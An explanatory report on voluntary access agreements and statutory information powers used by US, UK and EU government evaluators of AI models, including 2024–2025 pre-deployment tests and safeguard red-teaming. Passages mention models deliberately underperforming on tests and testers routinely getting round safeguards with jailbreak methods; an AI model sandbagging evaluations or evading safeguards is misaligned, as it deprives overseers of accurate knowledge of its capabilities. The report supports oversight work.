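# Voluntary access agreements and statutory information powers for government AI evaluators

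## Two legal routes by which a government can examine an AI model

An AI model is a program that a company builds by training it on very large amounts of data. The most advanced models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A government that wants to know what such a model can do, and what harm it could help with, has two legal routes. It can ask the company for access, which the company is free to refuse, or it can use a law that requires the company to hand over documents or open up the model, with a penalty if it does not. The United States and the United Kingdom have mostly relied on voluntary access. The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

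Companies test their own models before release and know more about them than anyone else does, but they also earn money from releasing them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that assess their own products, given how this has gone in other industries. Published material rarely gives the exact test conditions, and readers cannot tell from it whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the missing detail should stay secret because it would help competitors or attackers, so somebody has to read it on the public's behalf.

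Government officials are one candidate to examine an AI model, because those who work on chemical weapons or cyber defence can recognise a dangerous answer where an ordinary software tester might not, and can receive information that a company would not publish. A government may also want to know about a new capability early enough to prepare for it. Brundage and colleagues would still give much of the work to private auditors, partly so that the public does not depend entirely on the expertise and speed of governments.

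### The three government evaluators

The American body has had three names in three years, so this report calls it "the US centre" throughout. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. FedScoop, a news outlet on federal technology, reported that its main job looked more or less the same.

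The centre got its third name because President Trump ordered executive agencies in September 2026 to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By late October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the centre still tests ordinary AI models and not only machines cleverer than people.

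NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The list includes no power to compel a company. The centre can seek expertise from a taskforce that drew on more than ten federal agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

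Britain's evaluator is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name in Munich. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the name changed because the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release but does not regulate the companies that make them.

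The EU's AI Office supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its legal powers include evaluating models, requesting information and imposing sanctions, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. It also promotes the use of AI in European industry. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The British and European figures do not count quite the same thing, but they suggest that the AI Office has fewer technical staff than UK AISI, which has no such powers.

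### Depth of access

Permission to examine a model varies in depth of access, which is how far into the model an evaluator can look. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades access to the model as black-box (send inputs and read outputs), grey-box (see some of the numbers inside, or train the model further on one's own data) or white-box (see and alter everything inside). It grades information about the model, such as the developer's test records, on a separate scale. An evaluator usually needs some of both, and the two scales together give a rough ranking of levels of access.

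The lowest level of access is prompting through an interface. The tester sends the model questions much as a customer would and reads the replies. This is enough to measure how a product behaves. DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre, consists of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models. FedScoop reported that the models answered most of the time even when they had flagged the question as potentially dangerous. But when a model refuses or answers poorly, a tester who has only prompts can only guess whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

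A reduced-safeguard version removes much of that doubt. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. If the developer supplies a copy without some or all of these safeguards, the tester can measure what the model is able to do. This matters because a user may find wording that gets round the safeguards, and a thief who copies the model can remove them.

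Even then, the tester sees only the final answer. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, but developers often hide this reasoning from customers. A tester who can read it can look for signs that a model did badly on purpose, or that a harmless answer followed from a worrying plan. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, because the reasoning is another output. The reasoning may not accurately reflect the computation that produced the answer.

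Prompting a model does not reveal what its developer already knows about it, so an evaluator needs the developer's internal test records. These records vary widely in quality as evidence. The weakest is a bare assertion, perhaps a yes or no, about what the company found. A description of the method and the number of trials is better. Full reports with transcripts are better still, because a reader can see whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model or a half-hearted attempt to elicit the capability. They can also show whether the company reported only tests run with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

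Source code lets evaluators examine the software around a model as well as the test results. This software filters the model's output, gives it tools and lets it act in several steps, and it can change performance a good deal even when the model stays the same. Test records may include a claim that a filter blocks dangerous requests. An engineer can work out from the code when the filter runs, what it lets through, and whether the company tested the same arrangement that it sells.

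A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. An evaluator with direct access to them can watch the model's internal activity during a task and retrain it to bring out abilities that prompts miss. Charnock and colleagues expect this level of access to produce the most accurate assessments but also the most serious security risks, since a leak could give away the company's main asset. A developer can provide this access without handing over the weights by letting evaluators work on its own servers or at its premises.

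Some companies publish their models' weights, and evaluators can examine those models without anyone's permission. The US centre has assessed several Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST. The developer can still keep other material private, such as its test records and training code, and an evaluator who wants it must either ask the developer for it or compel its disclosure by law.

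With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

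### Asking and compelling

A voluntary access agreement is any arrangement by which a developer chooses to give a government evaluator access to models or information and faces no legal penalty for refusing. A common form is the memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to work together, which normally creates no duty that a court would enforce. The US centre signed one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the centre to receive major new models before and after their public release.

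A statutory information power allows a government body to require documents, answers or model access by law, with a penalty for not complying. The EU AI Office can formally request information from a provider (the AI Act's term for a developer) and demand access to its model, including source code. Until August 2026, the office could only engage with companies informally (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

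Suppose a developer has tested whether its new model can help someone break into a computer network. A government evaluator asks for the test report, and the developer declines.

Under a memorandum, an evaluator that is refused the report can ask again, offer stricter confidentiality, complain to ministers, or record in its own findings that it did not see the report. The developer may give way because it values the evaluator's advice or wants to avoid a quarrel with a government, but it faces no fine if it still refuses.

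Under the AI Act, a provider that refuses a formal request is in breach, whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing, or for sending an incomplete or misleading report. Fines are not automatic, because officials must decide to make a formal request and then to pursue a company that ignores it. Christoph, writing in May 2026, thought it an open question whether the AI Office would use such requests routinely or only in exceptional cases.

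A company can have a voluntary agreement with one government and legal duties to another. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the American memoranda, and the AI Act applies to the models they offer in Europe. They could therefore give a test report to the US government voluntarily and be legally required to give the same report to the EU.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

An evaluator needs to know much more about an access arrangement than whether it is voluntary or mandatory. A law may cover few companies or allow long delays, and a voluntary agreement may give access to more of a model than any statute has so far. Evaluators can compare arrangements by asking six questions.

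1. Whom does it cover? An agreement reaches only the companies that sign it. A law reaches every company that fits its definition, including the unwilling ones.
2. What triggers a request? It could be a planned release, an accident, or simply an official's suspicion. If only a public release counts, the arrangement misses models that a company uses internally, and Brundage and colleagues point out that these can do harm too.
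3. What may the evaluator ask for? This is the question of depth: prompts, a reduced-safeguard version, visible reasoning, test records, source code or weights.
4. By when must the developer answer? A complete report that arrives after the release cannot inform the decision to release.
5. What follows a refusal or a false answer? There may be a fine, a court order, a loss of goodwill, or nothing at all.
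6. What may the evaluator do with the result? It might only advise the developer. It might publish, warn other agencies, or order changes. The AI Office can in the extreme case have a model withdrawn from the European market.

### Demanding an answer and verifying it

A government's right to an answer from a developer does not give it a way to verify that answer, which means testing it against evidence the developer does not control. A penalty for lying gives a company a reason to be truthful, especially if it expects to be caught, but does not help the government detect a lie.

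OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of the most limited kind of disclosure. A regulator that obtained the same statement under threat of a fine would have more reason to believe it, but could not check it from the statement alone. It would need the internal results, and preferably a chance to rerun some of the tests on the model. An evaluator with voluntary access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards may therefore be better placed to check a claim about capability than a regulator with a complete set of documents and no model.

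Deeper access helps evaluators, but they still depend on the developer. The company selects the files and usually runs the server on which outsiders test. Testers must trust that the model on that server is the one the public will get. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, with only the highest allowing auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

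An outside regulator typically starts with inputs, outputs and whatever else it can observe for itself, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), and it needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to examine anything deeper. A statutory power can penalise a refusal to cooperate. A business that runs another company's model in its own products may also hold useful evidence, in logs of the prompts it sent and the actions the model took. Those logs can be evidence against a developer's account of an incident, but a regulator cannot compel the business to hand them over under a power that applies only to the developer.

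## 2023 to August 2024: the first testing promises and the two US memoranda

Governments asked for early access to AI models before they had many people who could test them. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. TNW noted in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share. The department responsible employed one AI researcher at the time, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

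In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven developers, and eight more joined in September. Among other things, they promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and to have people inside and outside the company search their models for flaws by attacking them, which is called red-teaming. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's best at the time. The White House expected the promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

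### The Bletchley testing plan

Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration about the risks of AI. The testing plan came out of a smaller meeting on the second day, which did not include China. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

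The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the British chair's statement of what the participants had accepted; nobody signed a testing agreement. The participants accepted that developers are responsible for testing their own models, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders also evaluate the most advanced models, before and after release. The governments planned to hire testers, work towards shared methods and, if they could do so securely, share results with other countries where people would use the model.

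No company promises in the statement to hand over a particular model. The statement sets no dates, depth of access or consequence for refusing. It describes each government's role mainly in terms of models developed in its own country. Most of the companies at the meeting were American, so under the statement Britain had a weaker claim to OpenAI's next model than the United States did. But the statement preserved every government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models released in its country.

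Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, described a stronger commitment to the House of Commons committee. He said leading developers had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, "to do pre-deployment testing of those models for the most extreme risks". A company that withheld its next model from government testers would break the agreement as Clifford described it, but not the written statement.

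The UK institute's first task was to prepare for the models due in 2024. In February of that year it reported that it had begun testing models before their release. By May it had tested one unreleased frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), which it did not name, and it wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies". All the results it published that month came from models that were already public. Among other things, the institute found that even basic tricks of wording could get round those models' safeguards.

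The news outlet Politico had reported in April that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model, Gemini, before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so, which could mean that they had refused, were still negotiating, or had nothing close to release. The report fits the institute's own count of one model, but when MPs asked Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, she did not confirm which models the institute would test.

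The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government which models the institute had tested before release, which models it had failed to obtain, and whether any developer had declined to make a change the institute asked for. The committee also wanted ministers to name any company that had refused access and publish the company's reasons, which was the only penalty available.

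Even with access to a finished model, an evaluator who does not know what is in its training data will find it very hard to judge whether it has unforeseen or dangerous capabilities, according to *Safety first?* by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Many evaluators told the institute that current testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators.

Cooperation improved when Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Two months earlier, Politico had listed Anthropic among the companies that had not yet given access. UK AISI shared its results with the US centre under a memorandum the two governments had signed that April. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that by November the institute had tested 16 models in a year, including one from OpenAI. Officials said developers had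 come forward because the institute was "world leading", but the officials still wanted the legislation ministers had promised because it would make working with more companies easier.

### Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act

Meanwhile, the United States had started to make some disclosure compulsory. On 30 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley testing session, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 directed the Commerce secretary to require reports from AI companies within 90 days (Federal Register, 2023).

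The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models with a wide range of uses that could also pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own test, the order used training computation as a proxy for danger, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

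Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in just under 12 days, though actual training is slower. The government could therefore learn where someone might build such a model before anyone had trained it.

A developer had to report on three matters:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers;
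- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were kept safe;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

NIST was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

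This right let officials read about tests but not run them, so an official who learned that a model had failed to help with a weapon could not put the same questions to the model. The interim wording also covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested for biological risks had no such results to send. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard. This made it harder to compare different companies' results.

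Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But Section 4.2 did not require a company to wait for approval before releasing a system, and it gave officials no power to delay the release, even after an alarming report.

#### The authority behind the reports

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help presidents secure supplies for national defence. Section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, allows the president to require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. If someone defies a subpoena (a formal demand for evidence), the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

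Anyone who wilfully fails to do what the section requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The possible prison term is the more serious threat, since a large AI company could easily pay the fine. The section also bars officials from disclosing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks that rule faces the same maximum penalties.

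Section 705 also covers inspection of "premises or property", while Biden's order asked only for information, reports and records. The reporting system did not use the inspection power, so the question of whether a court would have let the government use it to test a model never arose.

#### From one survey to a proposed quarterly rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys industries that matter to defence, sent a compulsory questionnaire to AI developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed to make the reporting permanent, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

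Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS every quarter if it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS would send back an incomplete answer as many times as necessary, and the company would have 14 days to correct it each time. If BIS only wanted an earlier answer clarified, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could ask for longer. BIS could also ask about subjects not on its list.

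The proposal therefore had a procedure for late and partial answers but much less to address incorrect ones, because BIS would have no model on which to repeat the test.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The range started at zero because all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. The rule was meant for the next generation of models, and BIS expected to change the threshold as the technology advanced.

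Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought the Commerce Department's proposed rule might be the most significant American AI regulation yet. Bullock (2024) argued in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that voluntary commitments let companies decide what to share and when. Under the proposed rule, the government would choose the questions and could compel companies to answer.

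Critics objected to using a defence law for this purpose. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Act was an emergency statute that the government should not use in peacetime for matters with no direct link to defence production. Earlier governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994, and not for reports that would continue indefinitely.

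Bullock thought the criticism was reasonable as policy but weak as law, though no court settled the argument. Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defence to include critical infrastructure and homeland security, and section 705 does not limit a survey to a single occasion. Presidents of both parties had also used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis in 2000 and 2001.

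President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the quarterly reporting rule. Bullock, who would have preferred Congress to pass a law for the purpose, had noted that a new administration might scrap the proposal. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 in place, so a president could order another survey without new legislation while the Act is in force or for two years after it lapses. Trump's later Executive Order 14409 instead covers companies that choose to participate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

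### The memoranda of 29 August 2024

The US centre wanted access to the models themselves, which the compulsory reports did not provide. On 29 August 2024 it announced its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, but FedScoop observed in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* that the new agreements went further because officials could examine the models.

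NIST said the memoranda covered access to "major new models" before and after release, as well as joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The centre also planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

Neither the centre nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda. The public record consists of NIST's announcement and the companies' statements, which describe the purpose of the agreements but omit most of the terms an evaluator would rely on in a dispute.

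NIST cited no statute as the legal authority for the memoranda. It said only that the evaluations would build on Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments. NIST's AI safety consortium, a separate research partnership with many members, used a template agreement based on 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a law that lets federal laboratories do joint research with outsiders. The memoranda may not resemble that template, so its terms can't be used to infer what the memoranda say.

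#### The six questions applied

The August memoranda covered two companies. They did not cover Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI, all of which had joined the Bletchley testing session.

Access depended on a company preparing to release a major new model to the public. NIST did not explain what made a model "major" or who would decide whether an upgrade counted. It also did not mention models that a company might keep for its own staff. The compulsory reporting system could cover those because it depended on the amount of computation used in training, not on whether the company planned a release.

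NIST described what the centre could ask for only as "access", which could mean anything from prompting a model through an interface to working with a reduced-safeguard version or the weights. A company could have satisfied the published description by providing an ordinary account a few days before launch. It may have promised much more in the memorandum itself, but outsiders cannot tell. NIST also did not state whether the centre could see a developer's own test records.

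There was no published deadline, so "prior to" release might mean two months or two days. The announcement also gave no time limit for answering follow-up questions. Less than two weeks later, BIS proposed a seven-day limit for answering follow-up questions about its own reports.

A refusal carried no known penalty, though the centre could still test the public version after release. NIST announced no procedure for settling disagreements, and it is not known whether either side could end the arrangement at will or how much notice it would have to give.

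The centre could use its results to advise the companies. The announcement does not specify whether the centre could publish them without a company's consent or warn another federal agency about a dangerous model. NIST claimed no power to stop or delay a release, even if the centre's findings differed from the company's.

Despite these gaps, the memoranda gave the government a chance to check what a developer told it, and UK AISI and the US centre began testing new models within months.

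In the autumn of 2024, two Commerce Department bodies had different access to AI developers' work. BIS could demand a developer's test results but had no arrangement to receive the model, while the US centre could receive the model under a voluntary agreement but had no power to demand the results. NIST did not mention any exchange between the two in its announcement. From January 2025 only the voluntary agreements remained, and the centre later renegotiated them.

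#### Why the companies signed

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told FedScoop that the centre's "wide expertise" would help Anthropic test its models rigorously before widespread use and get better at finding and reducing risks. This is plausible, since government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a private company cannot easily learn, but Clark's statement was written for the press.

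Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a more political reason. He was happy to have agreed on testing before release, and thought it "important that this happens at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. He added that the US needed to continue to lead.

Altman made that remark in the week California's legislature was voting on SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta had written to lawmakers with concerns about it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interpreted the remark as a dig at the bill, and noted that a company would face penalties for violating the bill, unlike a voluntary memorandum. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

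The companies' responses to the proposed BIS rule are some evidence against the view that they offered access to avoid regulation. When the bureau requested comments that autumn, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Bullock found that neither company objected to compulsory federal reporting as such. OpenAI, at least, seems to have preferred federal regulation to Californian regulation, rather than opposing any legal duty.

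## Late 2024 to early 2026: what evaluators did with voluntary access

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, less than two months after signing the US memorandum. The US centre and UK AISI had already tested the model and given Anthropic their initial findings. They also tested OpenAI's o1 and gave OpenAI their initial findings before its release on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly useful as evidence of what government testers could do with voluntary access.

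### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two evaluators ran separate tests and compared their findings. They tested Claude on biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and also tested the strength of its safeguards. Their tests of o1 covered the same areas except safeguards.

In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then called, describe how they used their access. Staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks, read the results by hand and fixed anything in the set-up that was limiting the model's performance. Then they ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could run commands and use software tools over many steps until it finished the task or reached a limit.

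The testers compared each model with others already on the market. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
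| UK AISI: "apprentice" cybersecurity tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% (see below) | 46% |
| US centre: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of o1's results were similar to or worse than the other models'. The exception was cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the others could. In biology, Claude did much worse than human experts on most of the US centre's multiple-choice questions, but with specialist software it outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

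The US centre brought in experts from other parts of government for the o1 tests. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

The worst result concerned Claude's safeguards, which the US centre got round in most cases using public methods. UK AISI added its own methods and found that testers could routinely get round the safeguards. NIST noted that researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

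#### What the scores could support

NIST's summary and the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give different results for o1 on the apprentice-level tasks. In the summary, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. In the report, both solved 46%. NIST updated its summary in February 2025, but the 36% figure remains. UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 cybersecurity challenges itself and kept them private, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to check which figure is right.

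Scores also changed between the two exercises. Claude averaged 57% on the machine-learning tasks in the first exercise, but in the second, the best of the comparison models, which included Claude, averaged only 49%. On the apprentice-level cyber tasks, the best score among the same group of models rose from 36% to 46%. The testers may have changed the tasks, the software around the models or the number of attempts, and some of the movement may be chance. A ten-point gap between two models in these tests is therefore weak evidence that one is more dangerous than the other.

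The testers acknowledged the limits of their work. They had a "limited period" of access, though neither NIST summary gives the number of days. They spent much less on each task than a person would have cost, so a determined user might get more out of the models. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

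Both technical reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. NIST's summaries describe questions, agent tasks, expert probing and, for Claude, attacks on the safeguards. They don't mention testers inspecting weights or having access to the developers' own test records. So the testers could check some claims about what the models could do, but there is no sign that they could check how the companies had reached their own conclusions.

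NIST published the Claude findings four weeks after the model's release and the o1 findings 13 days after. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the model's safety document, mentions the government tests but omits their results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also records that the tests took place. Customers could therefore learn on release day that two governments had tested a model, but they had to wait for the results.

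### Testing safeguards in 2025

Access became much deeper over the following year. UK AISI first tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, guessed that the institute had received only "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic's description of the test would have mentioned anything more. The guess relies on what Anthropic didn't say, but it fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding, a month earlier, that government testers could usually only prompt a model through an interface.

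On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of their work with the two evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the relationship began with consultations and grew into ongoing testing at several stages of a model's development. The government teams worked on Anthropic's classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which detect and block attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

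Anthropic gave the testers early versions of these defences and copies of its models with protection ranging from none to full. It also supplied documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses it knew about and what its policies prohibited. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell how close an attempt was to succeeding. The two sides were in touch daily at critical times.

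OpenAI made a similar arrangement with UK AISI in May 2025, concentrating on protections against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released;
- reduced-safeguard versions of its models;
- internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
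- the option of having some protections switched off, so that testers could examine the others separately.

OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The teams met about once a week until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, a month after ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain classifiers or better enforce its policies. The US centre, which had early access to ChatGPT Agent and kept testing it after release, found two serious security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. One of the testers' findings led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards, because a patch for that single attack would not have stopped related ones.

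The companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include, but the evaluators confirmed the outline. UK AISI wrote in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and safeguard details. NIST credited the US centre's work with concrete security improvements. Both evaluators directed readers to the companies' posts for details.

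The number of weaknesses also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI pointed out that an ordinary attacker would lack the testers' tools and their immunity from bans, and would find some of the same flaws much harder to reach. It also reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. UK AISI's view is better evidence than the count, but the public knows of it only through OpenAI.

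Safeguard testing suits developers because a company gains from learning about a weakness before criminals find it, and can usually fix the weakness and still sell the model. It has less to gain from an official finding that a model is too dangerous to release. Generous access for safeguard testing is therefore only modest evidence that a company would cooperate when a finding threatened a launch.

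### The British memoranda of 2025

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published memoranda with four AI companies during 2025. Each is voluntary and not legally binding. They differ in how much they promise the government's testers:

- Anthropic signed in February. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will continue their research on capabilities and security risks through the company's partnership with UK AISI.
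- Cohere, a Canadian developer, followed in June. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) provides that joint work "may include" research with UK AISI. Cohere did promise access to its latest models, but to people on government fellowship schemes.
- OpenAI's agreement came in July. According to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a bigger partnership with UK AISI and a new programme for sharing technical information.
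- Google DeepMind went furthest, in December. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company undertakes to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement lasts 36 months.

None of the four texts mentions testing before release. The Google DeepMind agreement does not define "priority", and its wording is close to the "early or priority access" that Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023. An evaluator could not use any of these texts to insist on access to a particular model by a particular date.

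In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), wrote that the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute. That is a fair description of the Anthropic memorandum, but under the other two, such work is only something the partnership "may" involve.

The working terms are probably set out elsewhere. Anthropic refers to separate agreements with each evaluator, and Google DeepMind had been testing models with UK AISI since November 2023, two years before its memorandum. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) presents the memorandum as a move beyond testing into wider research, with shared models and data and joint publications.

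Much of the memoranda covers other subjects, such as AI in public services, data centres and scientific research. The British government was asking these companies for investment and technical help while it tested their models. The memoranda state that they do not affect future purchasing decisions, but a minister who publicly criticised a company for withholding a model would still be criticising one of the government's partners.

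### How much the public learned

UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year. By December 2025 the total had passed 30, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. If the total was only a little over 30, the institute tested at about the same pace in its second year as in its first, and the main change was in how deeply it could examine models.

The totals are weak evidence of companies' willingness to share unreleased models, because they include models that anyone could already use and some whose weights the developer had published. UK AISI has not broken the totals down into tests before and after release.

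In *Our First Year* (November 2024), Ilott and Leung, then UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, warned that the institute's tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it could not publish all the results because they often contained sensitive material. For its first two years, the institute mostly shared its findings within government and with the companies.

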